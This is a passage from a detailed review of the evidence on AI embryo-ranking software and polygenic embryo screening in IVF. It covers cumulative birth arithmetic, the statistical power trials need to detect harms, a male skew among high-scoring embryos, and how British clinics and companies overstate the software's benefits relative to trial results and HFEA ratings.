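With a random order it would be 64%, so about 4 more patients in every 100 would have a baby with perfect ranking. This is the best reason to expect better ranking to increase births, and it matters most where patients pay for each transfer themselves. A time limit has the same effect, because some patients will still have embryos left when it expires. SelecTIMO, for example, counted only pregnancies within 12 months.

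Thawing matters much less. If the doctor transfers one embryo fresh and the laboratory freezes the others, it is better to transfer the best one fresh, because a frozen embryo might not survive. However, *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* cites a study of 3,439 frozen transfers in which 99.5% of blastocysts survived warming. At that rate, the best and worst orders in the example differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even at 95% survival, the difference would be about half a point.

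For couples who want more than one child, the order of transfer doesn't affect the total number of births, as long as they eventually use all the embryos. The chance that at least two of the three succeed is 35% in any order. Ranking is also less useful to a couple who want two children than to a couple who want one, because they need most of their embryos anyway. The expected number of transfers is 2.80 in the best order and 2.88 in the worst, a much smaller difference than for one child. The order does matter if the couple might stop after the first birth, or if the clinic discards some of the embryos.

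### Discarding embryos on a score

Suppose the clinic decides not to freeze the 30% embryo. With two embryos left, the patient's cumulative chance of a baby is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 70% instead of 79%. Among 1,000 such patients, 90 fewer would have a baby. The loss is larger for couples who want two children, whose chance of having both falls from 35% to 20%.

The clinic's success rate per transfer would improve. With all three embryos in the best order, it would have 0.79 births for every 1.80 transfers, or 44%. After discarding the weakest embryo, it would have 0.70 births for every 1.50 transfers, or 47%. A manager who looked at births per transfer would conclude that the new policy was working.

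Nobody would see the loss in an individual patient either. Her record would show two failed transfers and no embryos left, whether or not the third embryo had any chance of success.

A randomised trial could detect the loss if it followed patients until they had used all their embryos. It would need about 360 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 79% to 70%. But if the software led a clinic to discard a viable embryo from only one patient in ten, the average loss would be 0.9 percentage points, and the trial would need more than 30,000 patients per group.

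Bhide and colleagues reject cumulative live birth as "inappropriate" for time-lapse imaging because the technology aims to improve the first transfer, where a benefit from ranking should indeed appear. But a first-transfer outcome can't reveal harm from discarding embryos that the patient would have used later. Even SelecTIMO, which followed patients for a year, could have missed a difference of several percentage points in cumulative births.

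Genetic testing can exclude embryos instead of ranking them. *Cumulative live birth following preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy versus conventional IVF/ICSI*, a study of patients with unexplained repeated miscarriages, notes that about one in five patients whose embryos were biopsied had no euploid embryo. The study found no proven gain in births per egg retrieval and advises doctors to present this as a trade-off against possibly fewer transfers. Ranking software can avoid this trade-off if clinics keep every usable embryo, however low its score.

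### The case against embryo selection

In *Why the hypothesis of embryo selection in IVF/ICSI must finally be reconsidered* (2025), Gleicher, Gayete-Lafuente and colleagues argue that the field should largely stop trying to improve selection. They accept that basic grading by appearance separates better embryos from poorer ones. Beyond that, they say, each batch of eggs has a fixed chance of producing a baby, and choosing which embryo is transferred first can't raise it. On their account, better selection can at most shorten the time to pregnancy by a few months, and only for patients with many embryos. They want research money to go into obtaining better eggs.

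They also argue that there is little difference to select on, because sibling embryos resemble each other more than embryos from different patients do. If the three chances in the worked example were closer together, at 45%, 40% and 35%, the best and worst orders would differ by 0.16 transfers, half as much as before.

The arithmetic behind Gleicher and colleagues' main claim is correct, but they apply it too widely. They write that the choice of the first embryo does not affect cumulative chances at all, which ignores patients who stop treatment. They also say that selection has "universally" failed to improve cumulative results in unselected patients. Most of the trials they could draw on were too small to rule out modest gains, and Mol and colleagues found a higher cumulative birth rate with blastocyst transfer, though only across a maximum of three transfers. Their complaint that clinics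 have discarded large numbers of viable embryos after genetic tests is a separate argument, and it is stronger against discarding embryos than against ranking them.

Defenders of selection can reply that patients care about **time to pregnancy**. In the example, the best order saves 0.16 transfers per patient compared with a random one, or about two weeks on average if transfers are three months apart. A few people benefit more, since 10 more patients in every 100 succeed at the first transfer. But embryologists presumably do better than random already, so new software could add only part of this benefit. Ranking also saves no time for the 21% of patients whose embryos all fail. They need another egg retrieval, and delay may matter most for them.

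The reply based on miscarriage is promising in principle. Suppose one embryo has a 40% chance of a birth and a 5% chance of a miscarriage, and another has a 30% chance of a birth and a 20% chance of a miscarriage. Transferring the safer embryo first leads to 17 miscarriages per 100 patients, compared with 23.5 in the reverse order, with the same number of births.

The best recent evidence for this comes from a trial of a chromosome test rather than image-based AI. In the 2026 trial *Embryo selection by non-invasive preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy*, researchers tested the fluid in which embryos were cultured to help choose among them for older women. Miscarriages followed 21.0% of clinical pregnancies with the test and 27.6% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (−6.6 points, 95% CI −13.6 to 0.5). The test group had slightly fewer clinical pregnancies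 (47.6% against 49.9%) but slightly more pregnancies that lasted beyond 12 weeks (38.7% against 36.8%). Neither difference was significant, but if both were real, a trial that ended once a heartbeat was detected would have favoured the wrong group.

The evidence that time-lapse ranking reduces miscarriage has become weaker. Cochrane's pooled odds ratio of 0.63 suggested fewer miscarriages with software and time-lapse incubation than with conventional care, but the underlying evidence was of very low quality. In TILT, 8.7% of women in the time-lapse imaging group lost a pregnancy before 24 weeks, compared with 8.1% in standard care. In the KIDScore trial, early losses followed 21.2% of positive pregnancy tests with the software and 18.5% without it. Chance could explain both differences, but neither suggests a benefit.

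Cost is the easiest reply to check, at least in the Netherlands. Kieslinger and colleagues put the cost of a transfer at €386 and Eeva's fee at €100 per patient. In the worked example, replacing a random order with the best one would save about €61 per patient in transfers, which is less than the fee. The trial's actual costs up to an ongoing pregnancy were €148 higher per couple with Eeva than with conventional care (95% CI 81 to 214). (The paper's headline figure of €237 also includes deliveries, and the Eeva group happened to have three more sets of twins.)

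Faster laboratory work makes little difference to these sums. The study values a technician's time at €0.02 per second, so the three minutes per patient that iDAScore saved would be worth about €4. A cheap tool could be better value in a country where a transfer costs thousands, and the prices in a health-system analysis don't capture what a failed transfer means to the patient. But a company that claims its ranking software saves money would need to show that the software reduces the number of transfers, and none of the completed trials described here has shown that.

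## Outcomes after birth: rare harms and polygenic scores

Changing the order of transfer may not change how many patients eventually have a baby, but it changes which embryos become children. Researchers know very little about those children. In the iDAScore trial, only 212 women gave birth after the software chose their embryo. Larger studies of newborns mostly cover babies from embryos that embryologists chose and researchers scored with the software afterwards.

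### More boys among high-scoring embryos

Researchers at a hospital in Wuhan used iDAScore to score 6,291 frozen blastocysts that doctors had already transferred, then compared the roughly 3,000 resulting births across four score groups. They report in *Predictive Ability of an Objective and Time-Saving Blastocyst Scoring Model* that preterm birth, birth weight and birth defects did not differ significantly between the groups, but the share of boys did, at 48.2% in the lowest-scoring group and 61.2% in the highest. About 51% of naturally conceived babies are boys.

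Vitrolife did not train iDAScore to consider sex. The likely explanation is that male embryos tend to divide faster, so a model that rewards fast development would give them higher scores on average. Female embryos may divide more slowly because they spend energy switching off one of their two X chromosomes. An earlier study of the same software, *Correlation between an annotation-free embryo scoring system based on deep learning*, found 43.7% boys at low scores and 52.2% at high scores, but the difference was not statistically significant.

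Embryologists' grades seem to favour boys too. In one study that the Wuhan team cites, 72% of the blastocysts with the best grades were male, compared with 40% of those with a poorer grade. A trial that compares software with embryologists could therefore find no excess of boys in the software group even if both methods favour them. In the iDAScore trial, 53.5% of the babies in the software group were boys, compared with 58.6% in the embryologist group (P = 0.32), according to *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF*. The trial's birth counts give a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from about 14 percentage points fewer boys with the software to 4 points more.

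The finding is a useful warning, even though having a boy does not harm the family. The software seems to rank male embryos higher, which nobody intended, and no clinic could have noticed this in one patient's record. Sex is the easiest newborn outcome to study, because every birth record includes it and boys and girls are almost equally common. Even so, a study would need about 4,300 births per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 51% boys to 54%.

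### Why trials miss rare harms

Rare harms are much harder to detect. LOTUS, for example, enrolled 444 women and recorded no adverse events related to the software. If the true rate of some harm is p, the chance of seeing no cases among 444 people is (1 − p)⁴⁴⁴. That chance is still 5% when p is about 0.7%, so the trial can't rule out a harm that affects about 70 in every 10,000 people. Dividing 3 by the number of people gives approximately the same limit. Only about half of the women had the software, which raises the limit to about 1.4%.

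Birth defects are a harder case, because they also occur without the software. Suppose a ranking tool raised the rate from 3% of births to 4%. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the standard formula gives

births per group = 7.85 × [0.03 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.96] / (0.04 − 0.03)² ≈ 5,300

If 40% of patients have a live birth, each group needs about 13,000 patients. The iDAScore trial recruited about 400 women a year, and at that rate the study would take 66 years.

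The number of births needed is probably larger, because the software and the embryologist disagreed for only 34% of patients in the iDAScore trial. If birth defects rose from 3% to 4% among those patients alone, the overall rate would rise by 0.34 percentage points, and a trial would need about 42,000 births per group to detect the increase.

The Wuhan result on birth defects is therefore only mildly reassuring. With an average of about 750 births per score group, the study had a good chance of detecting a doubling from 3% to 6%, but not a much smaller rise. It also compared high-scoring embryos with low-scoring ones, rather than the software's choices with an embryologist's. There is no evidence that ranking software causes birth defects, but no study so far could have detected a modest increase.

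### What birth registers could add

Registers of IVF births could solve the sample-size problem. If one in ten of the roughly 100,000 US IVF babies reported for 2024 had come from an embryo ranked by AI, a register would include 10,000 AI-ranked births from that year and 90,000 others for comparison. With a comparison group that large, about 3,100 AI-ranked births would be enough to detect a rise in birth defects from 3% to 4%.

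For this to work, clinics would have to record which software and version they used and whether it changed the embryologist's choice. Researchers would also need to link the births to later medical records, since some conditions appear only in childhood.

Registers can't remove confounding, though. Clinics that buy AI may treat wealthier or healthier patients, which could easily move a birth-defect rate by one percentage point. Researchers have linked IVF itself to low birth weight, preterm birth and birth defects, but Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues (2024) note in *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* that it is still unclear whether the treatment or the parents' fertility problems are responsible. A register would be most useful for detecting large or unexpected differences, such as the excess of boys, that researchers could then investigate properly.

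### How a polygenic score ranks embryos

One kind of embryo ranking predicts outcomes that come decades after birth. It uses a *polygenic score*, which predicts a disease or trait from many genetic variants, each with a small effect. Several US companies compute these scores so that parents can choose the embryo with, for example, the lowest predicted risk of diabetes or the highest predicted IQ.

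To build a score, researchers collect DNA from hundreds of thousands of adults, some with the disease and some without. At each of 500,000 to a million or more positions in the genome, they test whether one version of the DNA is more common in people with the disease. This gives each variant a weight. A person's score is the sum

score = (weight of variant 1 × copies carried) + (weight of variant 2 × copies carried) + …

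where a person can carry 0, 1 or 2 copies. Suppose three variants have weights of 0.10, 0.05 and −0.08. An embryo with 2, 1 and 0 copies scores 0.25, and a sibling with 1, 0 and 1 copies scores 0.02, so the sibling has the lower predicted risk. Real scores use hundreds of variants or many more.

To score an embryo, the laboratory takes 5 to 10 cells from its outer layer and uses the parents' genomes to fill gaps in the DNA reading. Capalbo and colleagues report that scores from these small samples closely match those from larger ones, including samples taken from babies after birth. The main uncertainty is whether the score predicts what will happen to the child.

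Each embryo inherits a random half of each parent's DNA, so the variance of a polygenic score among siblings is about half of the variance in the whole population. Embryos from the same parents therefore differ enough to select on the score, but less than unrelated people do.

### Testing scores on adult siblings

Companies can't wait 60 years to see whether an embryo develops heart disease, so they use adult siblings as stand-ins. Researchers take pairs of siblings whose medical histories they know, use the polygenic score to choose one from each pair, and check whether the chosen siblings had less disease than siblings picked at random.

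*Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction* (2020) did this with 11,883 sibling pairs. It came from Genomic Prediction, one of the companies selling the test. The company combined scores for 11 diseases into one health score and chose the sibling with the better score from each pair. According to Capalbo and colleagues, the reduction in risk ranged from almost nothing for melanoma to 47% for heart attack, with a median of 20%. In a later study from the company that covered more diseases, the median reduction fell to about 8% and the reduction for heart attack fell to about 22%.

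This is in some ways better evidence than any of the image-based tools have. Both siblings grew up, so the outcome is known even for the one the score would have rejected, which avoids the problem of selective labels. The comparison is also within a family, like the choice parents face. *What do polygenic scores really predict*, from King's College London, points out that most polygenic-score studies compare unrelated people. A score can do well in those studies by picking up differences in wealth or ancestry between families. Capalbo and colleagues say that this inflates scores for cognitive and behavioural traits most, and scores for disease much less.

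Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, tested a polygenic score for breast cancer on 184 Chinese women from families in which one sister had the disease and another did not. Its accuracy was modest, with an AUC of 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.68). The AUC seems to be pooled over all 184 women, so it also compares women from different families.

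Wang and colleagues then applied the score to 1,722 real embryos from 310 IVF cycles. Choosing by score instead of by appearance lowered the chosen embryo's risk percentile by an average of 12 points, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations. With an AUC of 0.60, that would cut the odds of breast cancer by about 10%, lowering a daughter's lifetime risk from 10% to about 9%, for example. They stress that they measured only a change in the score, not a health benefit.

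### How much disease a few embryos can avoid

*Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) estimated the benefit with a *liability threshold model*. The model assumes that everyone has a hidden liability to a disease, with genetic and other causes, and that people above a threshold become ill. The table applies this model to three diseases, using prevalence and score accuracy from Capalbo and colleagues, and assumes that the chosen embryo is born.

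| Disease | Risk without selection | Best of two embryos | Best of five embryos | Couples screened per case prevented (five embryos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crohn's disease | 0.5% | 0.36% | 0.26% | About 410 |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.72% | 0.51% | About 200 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 7.9% | 6.1% | About 26 |

Choosing from five embryos reduces the risk of schizophrenia by about half, even though it lowers the average liability by only 0.22 standard deviations. Most people above the threshold are only slightly above it, so a small shift moves many of them below. But the absolute risk falls only from 1% to 0.5%. Orchid, another US company, reports relative reductions of 25% to 46% for eight diseases, also choosing from five embryos. Relative figures like these sound much better than absolute ones. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) gives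 the example of type 1 diabetes, for which a 35% relative reduction is an absolute reduction of 0.12 percentage points.

The benefit also depends on how parents use the scores. Lencz and colleagues found that rejecting only the embryos with very high scores, and picking at random from the rest, reduces risk very little, because most people who develop these diseases don't have very high scores. To get the reductions in the table, parents have to choose the lowest-scoring embryo.

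The Infinitesimal's critical essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* questions whether crossing a diagnostic threshold always matters. It simulates selection against severe obesity, defined as a body mass index over 40. Selecting among ten embryos cuts the risk by almost 45%, but lowers the average index in the affected families only from 41 to 40. A person who moves from 41 to 39.9 counts as a prevented case, although their health would hardly differ. The objection is weaker for cancer, which a person either has or doesn't have, but it may apply to schizophrenia if, as some genetic studies suggest, the illness is the extreme end of a range of symptoms.

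### Nucleus, Herasight and the 14-point IQ gap

Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits including height and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*. The test costs about $6,000 on top of IVF, according to Komando (2026), *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*.

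The company's headline figure is a gap of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, as Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports. Komando explains that this is the gap between the best and worst embryos in a batch. Parents who didn't use the test would on average get an average embryo, so the gain is about half of the gap, or 7 points. It shrinks further with fewer embryos. The expected gain is

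gain = 15 × r × 0.71 × m

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, r is the correlation between score and IQ, 0.71 allows for siblings being more alike than strangers, and m is how far the best of several random draws lies above average (1.54 standard deviations for ten embryos, 1.16 for five and 0.56 for two). A gap of 14.3 points implies an r of about 0.44.

| Embryos to choose from | Accuracy implied by Nucleus's claim | Upper bound in The Infinitesimal | Older score cited by The Infinitesimal |
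|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2 points | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 5.4 points | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.6 points | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Even these figures assume that the top-ranked embryo becomes a baby. If a couple has five embryos, each with a 50% chance of a live birth, and transfers them in order of score until one succeeds, the expected gain at Nucleus's accuracy falls from 5.4 points to about 3. For comparison, The Infinitesimal notes that a person's IQ score differs by an average of 8 points between two tests taken a month apart.

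Herasight, a competitor, has published more about how it tested its own IQ score. In 4,642 pairs of adult siblings, the score's within-family correlation with results on a short reasoning test was 0.36. After correcting for the test's unreliability, Herasight estimates a correlation of about 0.45 with underlying ability. The Infinitesimal's upper bound corresponds to a correlation of 0.37, but it presumably applies to measured test scores, and Herasight's uncorrected figure is just below it. A correlation of 0.44 is therefore plausible for a good current score. The "14 points" figure is misleading mainly because no parent gains the difference it describes.

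Herasight keeps its scoring weights secret, so outsiders can't repeat its test with the same score. Nucleus has released the weights of its Origin models, according to its press release *Genomics Goes Public* (2025), so independent researchers can test them on siblings. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the US advertising watchdog NAD found that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy for disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour in its advertising, and that Nucleus said it would appeal.

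### Sibling tests or a sixty-year wait

ASRM's ethics committee states that polygenic screening "should not be offered as a clinical service at this time" and that any use should be in supervised research. It considers selection for traits such as height or intelligence outside the scope of reproductive medicine. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) approved its own statement in November 2023. ASRM lists the ACMG and the European societies for human genetics and for reproductive medicine as calling clinical use premature. Capalbo and colleagues, whose review the European reproductive society supported, also want to restrict the test to research.

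ASRM correctly adds that nobody can properly assess the long-term accuracy of these scores until decades have passed. But if clinics had to wait for that evidence, they couldn't offer the test until about the 2080s, and by then the scores would be long out of date. Following the selected children wouldn't be enough either, because nobody would know how their unchosen siblings would have fared. A randomised trial would need about 4,700 children per group, followed well into adulthood, to detect a fall in schizophrenia from 1% to 0.5%. Clinics already test embryos for harmful variants in the *BRCA* cancer genes without such trials, although Capalbo and colleagues point out that doctors understand how those variants cause disease.

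Sibling tests are therefore the best evidence available soon, but they leave several gaps:

- **Ancestry.** Most of the data come from people of European descent. Accuracy can fall by more than 75% in African populations. For parents of mixed ancestry, the embryos themselves can differ in ancestry, and a score may end up ranking them by that instead of by risk.
- **Changing environments.** The siblings grew up decades ago. Some variants that shortened their lives did so by making people more likely to smoke, which would matter less to a generation that rarely smokes. Genomic Prediction's best result was for heart attack, a disease that better prevention could make much rarer. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* makes the general point that a score's accuracy in today's adults may not carry over to embryos.
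- **Small differences between embryos.** In the cycles that Wang and colleagues studied, the embryos with the highest and lowest breast cancer scores were typically about 25 percentile points apart, and only 55% of cycles had three or more embryos suitable for transfer. These were patients with unusually good prospects.
- **Side effects.** Variants that lower one risk can raise another. Capalbo and colleagues found few such conflicts between diseases, but selecting for more education may raise the risk of bipolar disorder. Researchers can look for these effects in siblings if they know which outcomes to check.

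Sibling tests also can't show what parents will do with embryo scores. For a couple who already have several genetically tested embryos that look equally good, using a score to break the tie has few downsides beyond the fee. The risks are greater if parents reject usable embryos or go through IVF only to get the test. Capalbo and colleagues report that a few prospective parents decided not to transfer any embryos after seeing the scores.

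## How clinics and companies describe the evidence

Like Nucleus Genomics, companies and clinics that rank embryos from pictures have described embryo selection more confidently than their evidence allows. They often treat a time saving, a regulatory clearance or an old accuracy figure as if it showed that more patients have babies. In Britain, some patients pay extra for the software because of such claims.

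### Britain and the Netherlands

*A paradigm shift in fertility care?* (van Blarikom and Perrotta, 2026) compares how clinic websites, newspapers and professional publications in the two countries write about AI in IVF. King's Global Affairs, a newsletter from van Blarikom's employer, King's College London, summarises the study in *AI Embryo Selection Keeps Failing Its Trials. British Clinics Sell It Anyway* (2026). The study analysed language, so it can show how clinics present AI but not how much this influences patients.

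Dutch basic insurance covers the first three IVF cycles for each ongoing pregnancy, at nationally capped prices. Insured care must be proven effective, and clinics may not charge patients for unproven extras. In the UK, patients paid privately for about three-quarters of cycles in 2023. Nobody regulates the price, which was around £12,000 a cycle in one recent survey.

Most Dutch clinics write cautiously about AI, and many tell patients about the disappointing result of a large Dutch trial, apparently SelecTIMO. This caution may also discourage patients from going abroad for better odds, as around 2,000 do each year. British clinics more often present AI as a paradigm shift from slow, expensive trials to data-driven care. Van Blarikom and Perrotta argue that this framing lets a clinic's own figures replace independent trials.

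National culture might explain some of the contrast, but ownership and funding probably matter too. Some Dutch clinics belong to an international fertility network, and they call the Dutch system too rigid and write about AI much as British clinics do. These clinics may also differ from other Dutch clinics in ways besides ownership and funding.

One British group in the study charges £995 a cycle for an AI tool it developed itself. It supports the tool with retrospective studies by its own staff, which show only a marginal gain. The description fits the clinic group Care Fertility, whose *Understanding your Additional Cost* lists Caremaps-AI, its own software for ranking embryos from time-lapse images, at the same price.

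Newspapers have made bolder claims. According to The Times, choosing embryos with AI could increase a patient's chance of a healthy pregnancy by up to 30%, but van Blarikom and Perrotta found no support for the figure. It is also hard to reconcile with the randomised trials. In the iDAScore trial, a 30% relative increase would have taken the pregnancy rate from 48% to 63%, a gain of over 14 points, but the confidence interval stopped at about 4. In LOTUS it would have meant a gain of 20 points, and the interval stopped at about 16. (The newsletter's headline goes too far in the other direction, since LOTUS did meet its noninferiority target.)

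### The regulator's black rating

The British regulator rates treatment add-ons, the optional extras that clinics offer on top of ordinary IVF. HFEA's *Time-lapse imaging and incubation* gives time-lapse a black rating for improving the chance of having a baby, whether software or an embryologist analyses the images. There are five ratings:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | High-quality evidence shows that the add-on works |
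| Yellow | Good studies conflict |
| Grey | There is too little good evidence to judge |
| Black | Moderate or high-quality evidence shows no effect |
| Red | The add-on may be unsafe or may make treatment less effective |

Together, the three trials that isolated time-lapse ranking are compatible with anything from about 5 fewer successes per 100 first transfers to 2 more. They rule out a large benefit but not a small one, so "no effect" is slightly too strong.

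A grey rating might be more accurate than a black one for deep-learning systems. The HFEA's advisory committee formally reviewed the evidence in July 2023, a year before anyone published a randomised trial of such a system. It discussed the iDAScore trial in October 2024, but no independent statistician had reviewed that trial, although one had reviewed the earlier studies. The committee's list of studies omits SelecTIMO, which would have strengthened the case for a black rating of older software.

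Some clinics have been slow to show the HFEA's current rating for time-lapse imaging. The HFEA's *UK fertility regulator launches improved ratings for fertility treatment add-ons* listed it as black in 2023. In April 2025, HCA Healthcare UK's *Time-lapse imaging (EmbryoScope)* still showed amber, from the older traffic-light system, and described it as a sign of promising results. Most of the UK clinic websites that van Blarikom and Perrotta sampled also showed the older rating. An earlier study by Perrotta and colleagues found that 90% of clinic websites had no link to the HFEA's site and 47% gave no price for time-lapse, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Information Provision on UK Fertility Clinic Websites*.

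Care Fertility has described the HFEA's rating of time-lapse in several ways. In September 2025, its price page still listed the rating as amber. *CareMaps-AI® Embryo Selection* gave it as black that same month, but added that the rating does not consider specific algorithms such as the company's own. *IVF add-ons* (2026), an article from June, states the black rating and explains it correctly. A month later, *What is Caremaps-Ai?* described time-lapse as not "currently HFEA-rated green", which would be true of a yellow, grey, black or red rating.

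The point about specific algorithms is partly fair, because a trial of Eeva or iDAScore can't show whether Caremaps-AI works. But the same page contradicts itself by promising "proven higher birth rates" while acknowledging "insufficient published evidence" for algorithms like this one. It also tells patients that the software shows staff "exactly" what chance each embryo has of becoming a baby, which no embryo-ranking model can do.

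Care Fertility's main evidence is its own 2017 study of more than 23,000 cycles, which found more births among patients under 38 when embryologists used the tool. Care Fertility attributes this result to "Caremaps" on its price page and to "Caremaps-AI" on its product page, so it is unclear whether the study tested the software now on sale. The study also appears to have been retrospective. Patients who can pay for an extra may be healthier or attend better clinics, and either could raise the birth rate even if the ranking had no effect.

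### Three claims and what their sources measured

Vitrolife's *iDAScore for embryo selection*, a recorded talk from 2024, has the subtitle "First RCT confirms deep-learning AI effectiveness". The main outcome of this randomised controlled trial (RCT) was pregnancy, and the trial failed to show that iDAScore was acceptably close to an embryologist on that measure. The description under the title mentions only a tenfold time saving, which the trial did find.

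When Alife Health announced the clearance of Embryo Predict in May 2026, its chief executive said that six years of work was now "validated". The company cited LOTUS as the supporting trial but included none of its results in the announcement. The FDA had accepted the software as an aid to embryologists and stated that the data did not support improved pregnancy outcomes. A patient who read only the announcement would probably assume that the software had increased pregnancies in the trial.

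The wording had become more careful. Seven months earlier, Alife Health (2025) described the software as ranking embryos by "their likelihood of resulting in a clinical pregnancy", whereas the FDA summary calls the score "not a direct prediction" of clinical pregnancy. These statements don't strictly conflict, since a score can rank embryos usefully without being a probability. The May announcement avoids the apparent conflict by calling the score "adjunctive information".

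The same announcement cites "published research" that fertility specialists disagree about the best embryo 34.6% of the time, or 44% when there are three or more to choose from. Both figures match the results of ROVER, Alife's own study with simulated patients, and count every case in which at least one of five embryologists differed from the others. For the 34.6% figure, two embryologists picked at random would have disagreed in about 14% of cases if every split was four to one, and in about 21% if every split was three to two. A patient usually depends on one embryologist's choice, so the rate of disagreement between two embryologists is a better guide to how often that choice would change with a different embryologist.

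Alife Health's *RSC Bay Area Is First in the Nation to Deploy FDA-Cleared AI* (2026), a release issued jointly with a Californian clinic, wrongly calls Embryo Predict the first IVF AI to achieve FDA clearance. The FDA had cleared CHLOE BLAST nine months earlier, and Fairtility had already advertised that product as the first.

The third claim is that AI predicts outcomes with 81.5% accuracy, compared with 51% for embryologists. This often-quoted comparison comes from Salih, Austin and colleagues (2023), in *Embryo selection through artificial intelligence versus embryologists*, a review of 20 studies. The AI figure is a median from four retrospective studies in which the models used both images and clinical information. They predicted different things:

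| Accuracy of the AI model | What it predicted |
|---|---|
| 97.5% | Embryo grade |
| 86% | Clinical pregnancy |
| 75% | Embryo grade and ongoing pregnancy |
| 67% | Live birth |

(The median of these four numbers is 80.5%, not 81.5%, but that is the least of the problems.)

The 97.5% came from a test on images of 283 embryos, all graded good or poor, with none in between. The score shows that the model could reproduce clear-cut grades, but not that it could choose between two good embryos or predict whether either would become a child. Salih and colleagues report that this model beat embryologists by 45 points at relating embryo quality to implantation, but their own table lists a different task for it.

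Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a model ranks embryos. If 30% of transfers succeed, a model that always predicts failure is 70% accurate without ranking any embryo above another. The review also labels the studies' results as AUCs in its main table but describes the same numbers as accuracies in the text.

Salih and colleagues were more careful than many people who quote them. They judged the studies too different to combine in a meta-analysis, and concluded that nobody had shown any of the systems to be good enough for clinical use. However, they also wrote in the abstract that AI "consistently outperformed the clinical teams", which is easier to quote than their caveats. Their search for studies ended in January 2022, before results were available from either the iDAScore trial or LOTUS.

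### The case for offering the software

Companies and clinics have good arguments that don't depend on higher pregnancy rates. The best supported is that the software saves time. iDAScore saved about three minutes per patient in its trial, and Fairtility (2025) claims that its CHLOE software makes embryologists 33% more efficient. A busy laboratory could use the time saved for work that only a person can do.

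Software also makes a patient's ranking depend less on who is working that day. In *Caremaps AI*, an article for Care Fertility, Smith (2026) lists more consistent assessment as a possible benefit. Across ROVER's 1,257 simulated patients, the software's picks led to 43 more pregnancies than one embryologist's picks, or 3.4 more per 100 patients, but 13 fewer than another's. So software might increase pregnancies at a clinic with weak graders but reduce them at one with excellent graders. These differences are uncertain because the study reused the same embryos many times.

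Some patients value the extra information for its own sake. Staff at CRGH, a London clinic, told Femtech World that embryo videos give patients "some of the power back" and that phone calls have become shorter. Care Fertility gives patients a video of the transferred embryo to keep, and says many patients find the technology reassuring.

Defenders can also argue that adults have a right to spend their money on this. The HFEA knows of no additional risk from time-lapse, and it gives patients clear ratings and lets them decide. This argument is reasonable if a patient has seen the black rating, understands it and still wants time-lapse, but it is much weaker if the clinic's website shows an amber rating or promises more births.

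Van Blarikom and Perrotta object that even clear information may not be enough, because hope and the fear of later regret count for more than evidence in fertility care. Care Fertility acknowledges much of this in its own article, citing a 2023 study in which patients tended to assume that an add-on was necessary if a professional mentioned it. In the UK, 73% of fertility patients had used an additional test, treatment or emerging technology, according to HFEA figures quoted in the Science Media Centre's *What is the evidence for the majority of IVF ‘add-ons’?* NICE, which writes treatment guidance for the NHS in England, noted in 2025 that only 37% of patients said their clinic had explained the risks of add-ons.

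### Who should pay for saved laboratory time

If the main benefit of the software is faster laboratory work, the clinic benefits and should pay for it. Van Blarikom and Perrotta ask why patients are paying instead. They also point out that companies build the algorithms from patients' embryo images and then sell the algorithms back to patients.

If a private clinic moved the fee into its general price, patients would still pay for the software, but the clinic's incentive would change. A clinic that can't charge separately for software will buy it only if it saves enough staff time or attracts enough patients to cover its cost. At the Dutch rate for a technician's time, the three minutes iDAScore saves are worth about €4, which would not justify a fee near £995.

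A separate fee makes more sense if the software raises the chance of a baby. Suppose a £12,000 cycle gives a patient a 30% chance, or £400 per percentage point. To be equally good value, a £995 add-on would have to raise the chance by about 2.5 points. That is just above the largest increase compatible with the three time-lapse ranking trials combined, and Care Fertility cites no randomised trial of Caremaps-AI. The HFEA suggests that patients consider whether to put such money towards further cycles instead.

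The HFEA and other professional and patient bodies took a stricter line in a 2023 consensus statement, agreeing that clinics should offer treatments without strong evidence of safety or effectiveness only in research, and should not charge patients extra to take part. Under that rule, a clinic could still use unproven software to rank a patient's embryos, but only in research that tests the software, and she would not pay £995 for it.

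### Why sales run ahead of the evidence

A clinic can tell on the first day that software saves time. Finding out about births takes most of a year, and finding out whether the software caused any of them requires a large trial. RSC Bay Area, the clinic in Alife's announcement, was using Embryo Predict routinely within 18 days of the software's clearance. The announcement described this as turning the clearance "directly into patient benefit with no delay". The first babies from transfers that used the software are due in about February 2027.

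Even after the babies are born, a clinic can't tell from the births whether its claims were right. Care Fertility advertises that thousands of babies have been born after treatment with Caremaps-AI. If a third of 10,000 transfers lead to a birth, a clinic can advertise thousands of babies whatever method it used to choose the embryos. A patient whose transfer fails can't know whether another embryo would have worked, so she has no particular reason to complain about the software.

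Clinics that wait to adopt AI embryo selection may lose patients to clinics that don't. A member of the CRGH team predicted that every clinic would adopt this type of technology, because patients would start to wonder why some clinics have it and others don't. Van Blarikom and Perrotta describe this as a self-fulfilling prediction, since clinics invest for fear of being left behind. Investors may add to the pressure. *Finance and fertility forty years after Warnock* argues that private equity has brought short-term goals such as expansion and higher revenue into fertility care. By September 2025, Fairtility reported that clinics outside the United States had used CHLOE with tens of thousands of patients, although the software had not been tested in a pregnancy trial.

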